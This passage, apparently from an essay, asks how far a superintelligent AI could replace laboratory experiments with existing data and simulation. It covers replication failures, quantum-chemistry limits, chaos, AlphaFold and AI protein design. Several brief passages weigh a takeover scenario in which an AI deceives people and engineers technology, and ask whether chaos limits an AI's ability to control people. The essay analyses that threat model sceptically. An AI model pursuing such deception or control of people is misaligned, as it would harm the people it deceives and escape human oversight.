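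Ding cites evidence that many negative results go unpublished. Franco and colleagues tracked completed social science experiments and found that the outcome strongly influenced whether researchers wrote them up. Many who found no effect never submitted a paper. In chemistry, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues showed that leaving out failed reactions affects what models learn about which chemicals react.

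Missing details can make even a published failure hard to interpret. Ding describes a modified antibody that shows no sign of binding to its target. It may bind weakly, the cells may have made too little of it, or it may have folded badly. If the laboratory recorded only the lack of binding, the result fits all three explanations. Measurements of how similar antibodies fold and how much of them cells make could gradually distinguish between these explanations, but someone would have to collect those data unless they had already been published.

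In the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which reported its results in 2021, researchers planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. None of the papers described an experiment fully enough for them to design a repeat without asking the original scientists. For about a third of the experiments, those scientists gave no help or didn't reply. The researchers ended up repeating 50 experiments from 23 papers. Where the originals had found an effect, the median effect in the repeats was 85% smaller. Only 40% of those effects passed at least three of the project's five tests of successful replication.

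A failed repeat doesn't prove that the first result was wrong, because the two laboratories may have differed in some way that nobody wrote down. Either way, an AI with only the papers can't tell which results would hold up in a new laboratory, or under what conditions. This supports the second premise much better than noisy measurements do. Intelligent reading might identify many of the doubtful papers, but it would not supply the missing details.

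### Whether anyone can know the limit

Both teams in the solubility dispute tried to separate the error that better models could remove from the error that nobody could. Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that the second kind cannot be measured. In their account, a prediction can be wrong because the model missed the true relationship, the outcome was hard to measure, or the facts given to the model were inaccurate or incomplete. Any remaining error is pure chance. But nobody can be sure of having eliminated the other sources, so nobody can know how much error is due to chance.

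Yan and Rahal write mainly about predicting people's lives, where the list of facts that might matter is endless. Their argument is weaker for laboratory measurements, because repeating a measurement reveals its random noise. The argument applies well to claims that a whole problem has reached its limit, because when a model stops improving, we can't tell from the curve alone whether the record contains nothing more or the model is missing something already there.

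In the enzyme study, for example, adding growth temperatures that other scientists had already recorded removed a good part of the error left by the first models. A deep neural network trained on the protein sequences had done no better than those models, so an observer could easily have concluded that the error could not be reduced.

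## Replacing experiments with simulation from known physics

An AI with internet access could look up the laws of physics instead of deducing them from a falling apple. Most of what happens in chemistry, biology and engineering follows from how electrons and atomic nuclei attract and repel one another, and physicists have had an equation for this since 1926. If an AI could solve that equation for any arrangement of atoms, it could calculate how a material or a machine would behave without building one. The third premise of the argument is that such calculations cannot make up for missing data.

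titotal argued in another 2023 essay that knowing the laws is very different from being able to use them.

### Why nobody solves the equation exactly

The solution to Erwin Schrödinger's equation is a wavefunction, which gives the probability of every possible arrangement of all the electrons. Electrons repel one another, so where one is likely to be depends on where all the others are, and physicists can't solve for them one at a time.

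Suppose a physicist divides space into a grid with 10 points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all. The wavefunction of one electron is then a list of 1,000 numbers. Two electrons need a million numbers, one for each pair of positions, and N electrons need 10³ᴺ. titotal gives the example of table salt, in which one sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them. Their wavefunction needs 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Electrons are interchangeable, so many of the numbers repeat, but storing the wavefunction would still take more than 10⁶⁰ numbers, in addition to the work of calculating them.

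Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular is density functional theory (DFT), which calculates only the density of electrons at each point. On the same grid, this takes 1,000 numbers however many electrons there are. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, explain that DFT would be exact if physicists knew one missing term, the exchange-correlation functional. This functional covers the subtler effects that electrons have on one another, and users must choose among hundreds of approximations to it. *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026) describes it as the main uncontrolled approximation in practical simulations. "Uncontrolled" means that users have no setting they can adjust to reduce the error steadily towards zero.

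The simplest version of DFT is the local density approximation, or LDA. At each point, physicists use the energy that electrons would have in a uniform cloud of the same density. GW, a more accurate method that takes more computation, usually starts from a DFT result and corrects each electron's energy for how the other electrons shift in response to it.

### titotal's band gaps

titotal tested these methods on the band gap, a range of energies that no electron in a material can have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs, and transistors depend on it. He asked how long it would take to calculate the band gap of any new material to within 1%, given its composition and crystal structure.

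The running time of LDA grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, and GW's as the fourth power. titotal assumed that LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core supercomputer, and ignored any other difference in speed between the methods.

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

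LDA often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. GW is much more accurate, but in the 2006 comparison titotal used, even a thorough version of it was off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. He concluded that no existing method could guarantee accuracy within 1% for every material in any practical amount of time.

titotal then applied the lesson to Yudkowsky's scenario, listing five things the AI would have to model accurately, including the people it deceives and the bodies of everyone on Earth. He estimated a more than 99% chance that at least one of them would be impractical to compute without extensive experiments. He stressed that these were guesses and that he wasn't an expert in most of the subjects.

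One reader doubted that physicists would still be using GW after another century of work, and thought a superintelligence might find a better approximation sooner. Another pointed out that AlphaFold had far outdone earlier methods even though the physics of proteins is just as hard to solve. titotal answered that the limit for proteins had turned out to be higher than people thought, but that we can't infer from this where the limit is for band gaps. He is right, but the same problem applies to his own argument that there is a hard mathematical limit to the accuracy anyone can reach in finite time, because nobody has calculated where that limit is.

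Another objection was that a problem may be intractable in general but easy in the case that matters, as with many route-planning problems. Proving that one plan is intractable also does not rule out a different plan. titotal replied that people who believe in an easier plan should describe it, since otherwise no evidence could count against their claim.

### How accurate the calculations are now

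*Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about band gaps than titotal had. It compares several methods with experiment. The table shows each method's average error, in electronvolts (eV), for 94 materials on which all the methods produced a result. For comparison, a particle of visible light carries roughly 2 to 3 eV.

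| Method | Average error (eV) |
|---|---|
| DFT, with the HSE06 functional | 0.82 |
| DFT, with the mBJ functional | 0.58 |
| GW, simplest version | 0.46 |
| GW, with a fuller treatment of how electrons respond | 0.31 |
| GW, repeated until the result stops changing | 0.60 |
| The same, with the attraction between an excited electron and the gap it leaves | 0.30 |

The best method is still far from 1% accuracy, and it required a lot of computation. Großmann and colleagues had hoped to cover 472 materials. They could attempt the more demanding versions of GW only for the 171 whose repeating unit has six atoms or fewer, and the best version finished on 101 of those. The project took several million hours of processor time, and single calculations used up to several hundred gigabytes of memory.

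Some of the accuracy also comes from errors that happen to cancel. The fifth method in the table is more rigorous than the fourth but less accurate, because the fourth's errors tend to offset each other. The best method gives diamond a band gap of 5.64 eV, close to the measured 5.5. It leaves out the vibrations of the atoms, which lower the gap by about 0.4 eV, but its other errors happen to lower the result by nearly as much. Correcting for the vibrations alone would make the answer worse. For copper chloride, where the errors don't cancel, the method gives 2.84 eV and the measured value is 3.4. A designer working with an unfamiliar material could not be sure that the errors would cancel.

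Yet the calculations were good enough to expose mistakes in the experimental record. One published measurement put the band gap of barium oxide at 4.8 eV, while the best calculation gave 4.07. Großmann and colleagues found two older measurements near 4.1, and signs that carbon dioxide had contaminated the surface of the newer sample. The dataset listed 5.5 eV for beryllium selenide, but they calculated 3.98. A later X-ray study had found 3.8, and the earlier experimenters had apparently measured a different gap in the same material. An AI could find errors like these throughout the record without doing an experiment, though the team relied on other people's measurements to decide whether the calculation or the experiment was wrong.

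How much an error of 0.3 eV matters depends on the design. Suppose a part works if its band gap is within 0.5 eV of the target, and the errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 0.45 eV, about what the best method achieved. The part has a 73% chance of working. A machine that needs 20 such parts, with independent errors, would work first time in about one case in 500. If the designer finds a layout that tolerates errors of 1.5 eV, the machine's chance rises to 98%. This is optimistic, because real errors include more large misses than a bell curve does. But a designer can choose materials whose band gaps are easy to calculate, whereas titotal's test requires an accurate answer for every material. For example, the best method tends to go wrong for materials whose highest-energy electrons hardly move through the crystal, and a calculation can identify those materials in advance.

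### Learning the missing term

In 2023, titotal thought machine learning was mostly useful for speeding up DFT, because models trained on DFT results could be no more accurate than DFT. He allowed that researchers might also use machine learning to improve the exchange-correlation functional. Luise and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, have since done this with a neural network called Skala.

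The team trained the 2026 version on about 400,000 energy differences between molecules or states of molecules. Almost none of these were measured in a laboratory. Most were calculated with slow methods based on the wavefunction, which agree with experiment to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol). For comparison, breaking a typical chemical bond takes around 80 to 100 kcal/mol.

On a standard collection of 55 chemical tests, Skala's weighted average error is 2.8 kcal/mol. The most accurate established functional in the comparison has an error of 3.2 and takes several times as much computation, while the widely used B3LYP has an error of 6.4. On graphics chips, Skala's running time is within 30% of a fast functional's. Skala became more accurate as the team added more varied training data.

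Skala's results are uneven. Its average error on a set of artificial molecules is 2.6 kcal/mol, while every other functional in the comparison has an error of at least 14, but Skala's training data included other strange molecules of this kind. On cages of 60 carbon atoms, Skala's error is 8.2, compared with 2.4 for B3LYP. The training set contains little about transition metals such as iron, and the team lacks accurate data for strongly correlated systems, in which the electrons' positions depend especially closely on one another. *Beyond the Ground State* (2026), which tests Skala on excited molecules, notes that its training data mainly describe molecules in their lowest-energy state. Programmers are also extending Skala to liquids and solids, as in *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026).

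Chemists call an error below 1 kcal/mol "chemical accuracy", and it matters because reaction rates depend exponentially on energy:

rate ∝ e^(−E/RT)

Here E is the energy barrier that the molecules have to cross, and RT is about 0.59 kcal/mol at room temperature. An error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 5. Skala's average error on the main set of barriers is 1.75 kcal/mol, or a factor of about 19 in the rate. That accuracy may be enough to tell whether a reaction takes a second or a century, but not to compare the rates of several competing reactions.

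Skala is evidence against a strong form of the third premise, because its developers improved predictions mainly by adding calculations instead of measurements. The developers still depended on past experiments to know that they could trust the slow methods.

### Wavefunctions without reference data

Another approach needs no reference energies. The average energy of a guessed wavefunction can never be lower than the true minimum, so physicists can represent the wavefunction with a neural network and keep adjusting it to bring the energy down.

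In *Neural Scaling Laws Surpass Chemical Accuracy for the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation*, Jiang, Wen and colleagues (2025) used this approach on molecules with up to 12 atoms and reached errors of about 1 kilojoule (a quarter of a kilocalorie) per mole. For benzene, the error fell steadily as they enlarged the network, and halving the error took a network almost four times as large.

In some cases, Jiang and colleagues' calculations went beyond what experiments had settled. A nitrogen molecule is two atoms joined by a bond, and its energy has been measured precisely only at bond lengths near the normal one. Those measurements don't determine the energy when the atoms are far apart, where two formulas fitted to the same data disagree by 3.4 kcal/mol. Jiang and colleagues calculated the energies in between and got a curve that also reproduces the precise measurements. Experiments had only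 narrowed the energy needed to rearrange a small ring of four carbon atoms to between 1.6 and 10 kcal/mol. Jiang's team calculated 9.2, and the best results from two unrelated methods agree to within 0.3.

The known laws determined these answers, even though the existing measurements did not contain them. The commenter in the Bankless thread argued that many possible laws fit the same data, but that made no practical difference here.

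Large molecules are difficult because the computing time for chemical accuracy grew as the 5.3 power of the number of electrons, compared with the 7th power for the standard high-accuracy method. At the 5.3 power, a molecule with 1,000 electrons would take about 20 million times as much computing as benzene, which has 42. According to *A Survey of Neural Network Variational Monte Carlo* (2026), programs of this type typically handle only tens of electrons.

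Researchers are reducing the computation these simulations need. *An ab initio foundation model of wavefunctions* (2025) describes a network, pretrained on 22,000 molecular structures, that reaches chemical accuracy with about a hundredth of the computation earlier versions needed. *Scaling Neural Network Quantum States for Ab Initio Quantum Chemistry* (2026) reports that larger networks also help on a molecule left out of the training, and that their advantage is clearer after longer optimisation. *Neural network backflow for ab-initio solid calculations* (2026) extends a related method to crystals.

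### What more computing buys

These difficulties all come from intractable computations, not noise, so faster computers and better methods both help. How much they help depends on how fast the required computation grows. The table shows what a million times as much computing would make possible.

| Method | How cost grows with electrons (N) | Gain from a million times more computing |
|---|---|---|
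| Exact, on titotal's grid | 1,000ᴺ | 2 more electrons |
| Neural wavefunctions | N^5.3 | 14 times as many electrons |
| GW | N⁴ | 32 times as many |
| LDA | N³ | 100 times as many |

Better methods can achieve more than better hardware. A method with GW's accuracy and LDA's speed would cut the time for titotal's 10,000-electron calculation from 19,000 years to 2. Skala is a smaller improvement of this type, and a superintelligence would probably find others. Quantum computers might also help because they can represent a wavefunction directly, but titotal expected them to do nothing useful for many years.

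Physicists can also combine methods by calculating a small region accurately, training a model that needs less computation on the results, and using that model for a larger region. Luise and colleagues hope that Skala will supply training data for such models. These models let physicists study far more atoms, but errors may build up from one step to the next.

### Which piece of silicon

A perfect solution for pure silicon would not give the exact properties of a particular piece of silicon. As titotal points out, one would also need to know whether the piece is crystalline, which impurities it contains, and its temperature and pressure. For example, adding one phosphorus atom per million silicon atoms makes silicon conduct electricity more than a million times better at room temperature.

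The band-gap benchmark contains similar cases. The measured gap of rubidium auride, a compound of rubidium and gold, drops from 2.75 to 1.35 eV when the compound melts. For copper sulphide, the calculation for an ideal crystal gives no gap, but experimenters measure one of 1.1 to 1.2 eV, probably because the atoms in real samples are partly disordered.

More computing won't supply this missing information. An AI studying an existing object would have to measure it or have someone else do so. An AI designing a new object has more freedom, because it can specify how pure the material should be. But somebody has to check that the product matches the specification, unless the supplier's process is already reliable. The AI could also choose a design that works over a wide range of impurity levels and temperatures, and simulate many variations to see whether any fail.

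### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Some systems are hard to predict even though the equations are easy to solve. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting measurement grows exponentially:

error after time t = δ × e^(λt)

where δ is the error at the start and λ is how fast it grows. If a forecast is useless once the error reaches some size Δ, the forecast lasts until

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

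This is the prediction horizon. Each tenfold improvement in the precision of the first measurement extends it by (ln 10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, however hard the improvement is to achieve.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), written for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, works through the example of a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres and is a distance L of 5 centimetres from the next. If two balls start on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart, they hit the first disk where its surface faces in slightly different directions, so they leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. When they reach the next disk, they are at least 2L/R = 5 times as far apart as before. The table shows how many bounces it takes for the error to reach the radius of a disk, when one ball may hit the middle of the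 next disk and the other may miss it.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |

Each tenfold improvement in aim adds about 1.4 predictable bounces. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This reason is wrong for such a heavy object, because the uncertainty principle constrains larger masses less. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second, it would allow predictions of a little over 20 bounces. Rough surfaces and the thermal motion of atoms probably make 12 about right in practice. The mistake hardly affects the argument, since placing the ball ten million times more precisely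 adds only 10 bounces.

Noise limits simulation of chaotic systems. An error too small to matter at the start grows until it swamps the prediction, and more computing can't recover the lost information.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, which introduces a wider investigation by AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos puts low limits on some abilities, even for a mind with unlimited computing power. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If whole brains do too, an AI might be unable to predict people well enough to control them precisely for long. Heninger and Johnson think this is likely for some aspects of behaviour but treat it as an open question. They also accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path isn't. For example, a forecaster can say how often it rains in Paris in April without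 being able to say whether it will rain there on a given day next year.

A ceiling on prediction may also be well above what people achieve today. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts that longer forecasts may need exponentially more measurements, but argues that humans are not necessarily close to the limit. In a forecasting tournament about world events, the best participants were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. Most of these top participants had no special expertise in the subjects of the questions.

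### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

Heninger and Johnson say that weather simulations become useless after about 10 days, when they do worse than historical averages for the same place. Meteorologists usually put the theoretical limit at about two weeks. The formula above may overestimate how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, argued in 1969 that errors in small features such as clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones. Each improvement in measurement would then extend the forecast by less than the one before, and even nearly perfect measurements could not extend it past a finite limit.

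Forecasters now also use neural networks that learn from decades of past weather. One of these, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, made better 10-day forecasts than the leading physics-based model on most measures. Better processing therefore extracted more of the information in the available observations, which is consistent with the data processing inequality.

In 2025, the atmospheric scientists Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used GraphCast to test the two-week limit. They adjusted the starting conditions of each forecast to make the forecast match the weather that followed. The average error at 10 days fell by 86%, and the forecasts remained better than historical averages for more than 30 days. Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because the adjustments required knowing the later weather. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into another neural network, Pangu-Weather,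 the error fell by at most 21%. Much of the adjustment had apparently made up for faults in GraphCast rather than errors in the measurements.

Neural networks may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that very small errors hardly grow in the neural network Pangu-Weather, although they grow quickly in physics-based models. Long forecasts by such a network are therefore weak evidence against the two-week limit on weather prediction.

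### Control without long forecasts

People can still play pinball well despite the limit on prediction that Heninger calculated. He notes that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and shoot it up ramps where its path is predictable, keeping it away from the disks. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, one reader objected that this undermines his conclusion about skill, since a limit on prediction doesn't limit the score. Another quoted a claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because they get tired.

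A player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would not need to predict 12 bounces. If each correction leaves an error of 0.1 millimetres, the error grows to about 0.5 millimetres by the next bounce, and the player can keep correcting it indefinitely. Engineers control the hot, turbulent gas in experimental fusion reactors similarly, using systems that react very quickly but predict only a short time ahead. The reader argued that speed, accurate prediction and strong interventions can substitute for one another. Chaos can also make control easier, because a tiny push at the right moment has a large effect.

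However, correcting the ball requires seeing where it is. This kind of control replaces long-range prediction with constant new measurements, so it doesn't help an AI that has to rely on old data. It would help a machine with its own sensors, as long as the designer knows how the machine responds to each correction.

Other ways of controlling a system need no measurements while it runs. An upside-down pendulum normally falls over, but it stays upright if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* uses a similar example to argue that engineers can make a chaotic system predictable. It also objects that the argument from chaos would imply that humans can't make plans either. To show that a superintelligence could do little better than people, someone would have to show that people have already found most of the regularities in the world.

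This is a good reply to a claim about intelligence in general, but whether it helps with a particular invention depends on how much of the situation the designer controls. An engineer can keep the parts of a machine stiff, cold and far apart so that small errors don't grow, and some proposals for nanomachines rely on this. Someone designing something to work inside a human body, however, has to take the body as it is.

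## Predicting and designing proteins and drugs from existing data

A typical protein has more than ten thousand electrons, far too many for the most accurate quantum calculations. Yet AI can now predict the shapes of most proteins within minutes and design new ones that often work the first time a laboratory makes them. These programs learn patterns from existing measurements instead of solving Schrödinger's equation. Their success is the strongest evidence that computation can replace a lot of laboratory work.

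### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from a gene, but measuring the shape of one protein can take months or years. After decades of effort, experimentally measured shapes covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021).

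AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe a process that goes roughly like this:

1. Search databases of natural proteins, the largest of which has over two billion sequences, for relatives of the protein, and line them up.
2. Find positions that tend to change together. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often does damage unless the other changes too.
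3. Estimate which amino acids are close together, and make the estimates consistent. If A is next to B and B is next to C, then A can't be far from C.
4. Place the amino acids in three dimensions, then run the result through the network again several times to refine it.
5. Estimate how reliable each part of the prediction is.

The network learned to do this from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. In 2020 the archive held roughly 170,000 structures of about 100,000 different proteins, though the team trained only on those released by April 2018. They then used the network to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, and trained a new network on the most confident predictions and the real structures. Adding the predictions made the new network considerably more accurate. By the data processing inequality, the predictions contained no information beyond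 what was in the sequences and the archive, but they helped the network use more of that information.

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 round of CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), which is less than the width of a carbon atom, about 1.4 ångströms. The next best entry had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

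Newer models also predict how proteins fit together with other molecules, which is harder. Chai Discovery's *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) reports that the company's model predicted this very accurately for 34% of antibody-target pairs, twice the share for its previous model.

### What the protein example proves

In 2023, Yudkowsky cited AlphaFold in response to *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a post arguing that nobody can design nanomachines without new experiments. He said the same style of thinking would have led people in 2008 to conclude that even a superintelligence probably couldn't solve protein folding, and that people had told him so at the time. He had thought protein folding was the hardest step on an AI's path to nanotechnology, and had claimed only that a superintelligence could predict the structures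 of proteins chosen because they fold unusually predictably. AlphaFold, which is far short of superintelligence, later learned to predict the structures of natural proteins in general.

Another commenter also remembered the question as controversial but had trouble finding people who had called it infeasible. Sceptics would have had good reasons, since CASP results improved only slowly from the mid-1990s until 2016 and difficult proteins remained out of reach (*AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*). A forecaster who extended that trend would not have predicted the results of the next four years.

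The usual reply is that AlphaFold depended on a huge number of experiments. In *Starting at Go* (2023), the cell biologist James Rothman credits decades of work by the people who measured structures. AlphaFold 2's accuracy also drops substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences, while having more than 100 adds little. When Jumper and colleagues removed two databases that include DNA from soil and seawater, the average score fell by 6.1 points out of 100. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. AlphaFold 2 was also much less accurate on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other kinds of protein.

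One commenter in the thread added that AlphaFold 2 still makes errors, for instance in long loops, and that these errors would accumulate in a one-shot design.

AlphaFold is a counterexample to the second premise for most protein structures, since the existing data were informative enough to predict them despite the noise. But those data were unusually good. They included about 100,000 solved protein structures and billions of sequences that natural selection had in effect already tested. Someone designing a machine unlike anything in nature would have no such data.

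The third premise, that physical laws and simulation don't fill the gap, holds up better. Jumper's team describe simulating the folding of even moderately large proteins as intractable, and AlphaFold's success did not change that. But the fourth premise doesn't follow from the third here, because AlphaFold infers a protein's structure from measurements of other proteins. The sceptic assumes that an answer has to be measured if it can't be calculated.

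Yudkowsky's more modest claim about specially chosen proteins has also held up, because a designer can choose proteins that are easy to predict and doesn't have to understand every natural protein.

### Proteins that bind to a target

Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, called the target. Antibodies do this naturally, and researchers also design smaller molecules to do it. Anything that attaches is a binder, and the hit rate is the share of tested candidates that bind. According to Naughton's *How to Design Antibodies*, scientists used to screen billions of candidates to find a good antibody. For many targets, they now need to screen only tens. BindCraft, one tool that made this possible, runs AlphaFold 2 in reverse, starting with a shape that should fit the target and working back to a sequence.

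Chai Discovery chose 52 targets for which the Protein Data Bank had no antibody. Its model, Chai-2, designed up to 20 antibody fragments for each target, and the company tested them in a single round. This was its first attempt at nearly all of the targets, and it found binders for half of the 52. Earlier computational methods rarely had hit rates above 0.1%.

In Shanehsazzadeh (2026), *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, two of Anthropic's Claude models designed protein binders. People chose the targets and wrote a long guide to the method, but Claude decided where each protein should bind, ran the design software and picked 30 designs per target in each campaign. Two outside laboratories made and tested them. 量子位 (QbitAI) reports in *19个项目18个成功，6个GPCR靶点全获命中！国产AI制药再破技术天花板* (2026) that the Chinese company MoleculeMind has published similar figures for its system MMDesign.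 For six of its targets, the company already had binders from earlier projects.

| System | Type of molecule | Designs tested | Hit rate | Projects or targets with a binder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-2 (2025) | Antibody fragments | 701 | 15.5% | 26 of 52 |
| Claude (2026) | Small proteins | 1,320 | 26.8% | 14 of 15 |
| MMDesign (2026) | Nanobodies and ring-shaped peptides | 453 | 30.7% | 18 of 19 |

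The targets and molecules differ, so the table doesn't show which system is best. At a hit rate of 0.1%, a laboratory has to test 1,000 designs on average to find a binder, compared with six or seven at 15.5%. Picking one design out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information. Chai-2 in effect supplied 7 of those bits from existing data, and the laboratory supplied the other 3.

The saving in laboratory time is smaller than these numbers suggest, because scientists can test huge numbers of candidates at once. Manifold Bio tested a million designs from an Nvidia model against 127 targets in one experiment and found binders for 68% of the targets. Even for a few dozen designs, laboratory validation still takes weeks, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*.

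Without those tests, nobody would have known which designs worked. The design that Claude ranked first bound its target 49% of the time. If a device needed five different binders, each with an independent 49% chance of working, all five would work on the first attempt only about 3% of the time.

The computer scores gave little warning of failure. None of the 90 designs for a bacterial protein called MBP worked, and only 3 of 90 worked for another target. The median scores for these targets were 0.68 to 0.70, while two targets with many binders had medians of 0.72. Shanehsazzadeh had chosen the scoring method by checking it on 3,532 designs that others had already tested, about 90% of which had failed. Those earlier results therefore helped Claude choose, but they didn't show which targets would be hard.

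These systems can go beyond the examples they learned from. For 98% of Claude's designs, a search of the Protein Data Bank found no protein with a similar sequence. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) describes a designed protein that binds the cancer drug exatecan, although neither of the main structure archives contained a structure of the drug. The designers could still start from familiar parts of the problem, because it was already known how proteins hold chemical groups like those in exatecan.

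Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that a later model than the one in the Claude study designed binders for three targets, and that these bound ten times more tightly than the best entries in earlier design competitions.

Sometimes laboratory feedback still improves designs a great deal. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes AI agents that designed aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that bind to a target. The agents worked in three rounds and saw the test results after each. For the protein myoglobin, the hit rate was 10.2% in the first round, 3.7% in the second and 33.5% in the third. The rate fell in the second round because the researchers began excluding molecules that stuck to the test material instead of the target, a systematic error that a computer could hardly have found in advance. For the other target, the hit rate rose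 from zero to 42%. The researchers also tested 12 scores from existing prediction software as substitutes for the laboratory rounds, and none did as well. This may be partly because archives hold far fewer structures of aptamers than of proteins.

An antibody contest also suggests that data on the target itself is valuable. In the contest, 29 organisations submitted 511 antibodies against part of the coronavirus spike protein. For one task, entrants received laboratory data from the first stage of improving an existing antibody. The winner, Aureka (2026), says that its design bound about 2,000 times more tightly than the original. It also says that, according to the published results, AI's practical value is currently clearest in this task.

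### Enzymes

Enzymes are harder to design than proteins that only bind a molecule, because they must also speed up a chemical reaction, which requires positioning a few atoms to within less than an ångström. In *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding*, Braun, Tripp and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in a single round. They ordered 36 designs for a reaction that splits a molecule in two. The laboratory made 35 of them, and 32 were active. The best sped up the reaction about five million times.

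This success depended heavily on earlier experiments. Braun's team built new proteins around four amino acids copied from an existing enzyme. That enzyme began as a computer design that worked poorly. Other scientists then improved it by directed evolution, in which a laboratory repeatedly mutates an enzyme and keeps the best variants, and this replaced the original active site with a completely different one. The new designs were one-shot only in the sense that nobody had tested those particular proteins before.

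Many of the 32 successes were weak. Twenty-two designs were no faster than a single well-placed amino acid could explain, and only seven were faster than that. The new method is still a large improvement on earlier one-shot designs for this reaction, which were orders of magnitude slower.

The review *Bridging Algorithms and Biocatalysis* finds that designed enzymes are usually less efficient than natural ones, and that design works best for enzymes that scientists have studied thoroughly. *Interplay of stability and dynamics* (Bhattacharya, Adornato and colleagues, 2026) describes a designed enzyme that reached its best performance after two rounds of directed evolution. Its designers had considered the arrangement of atoms halfway through the reaction but not how the starting molecule would bind. A better designer might have avoided that mistake without new data. It is less obvious that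 anyone would have predicted another change, which made the enzyme faster by loosening one part of the protein.

### How cells respond to genetic changes

Predictions have gone less well for whole cells. Researchers can turn a gene up or down and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. A model that predicted the results could replace many experiments, because humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which can be paired in about 200 million ways. Several teams have trained large neural networks on data from millions of cells, hoping to predict these results.

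Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven such models. They used an experiment in which other scientists had turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. The models learned from all the single changes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. For comparison, the researchers used a formula that simply adds the two separate effects on a logarithmic scale:

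activity after changing A and B = activity after A + activity after B − normal activity

For example, if changing A makes another gene four times as active and changing B makes it half as active, the formula predicts that changing both will make it twice as active. The formula can't represent any interaction between A and B. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the formula.

The researchers also looked at cases where the combined effect differed clearly from the sum, the ones a biologist would most want to predict. They found 5,035 of these among 124,000 measurements. None of the models identified them better than a baseline that always predicts no change.

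In other tests, the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene that had not been changed in the training data. None consistently predicted better than a simple linear model or the average of the responses in the training data. The best method was a linear model also trained on experiments on another type of cell. Training on large collections of undisturbed cells helped only a little. This fits the earlier example of genes X and Y, where a small experiment answered a question that observation could not.

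Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found a simple method that beat the best neural networks. *Systema* similarly found that averages did about as well as three established models on ten datasets.

Other researchers have since defended the neural networks. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reports that the large models do better on some measures of accuracy in several newer comparisons, and says "the jury is still out". *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes one of the newer models, which learns from the results of many genetic and chemical experiments. Its developers compared it with earlier networks and with a baseline that predicts no change, which is often easier to beat than one that predicts an average.

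Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues acknowledge that they used only four datasets, all from cancer cells or similar laboratory cell lines. Their results also don't show why the models failed. The data may lack the necessary information, or the networks may be bad at extracting it, as protein models were before AlphaFold. The contrast with proteins suggests that the data matter a lot. A protein usually has much the same shape wherever someone measures it, so 100,000 structures form a consistent set of examples. The effect of changing a gene varies between cell types, and scientists have tried only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

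### From a molecule to a medicine

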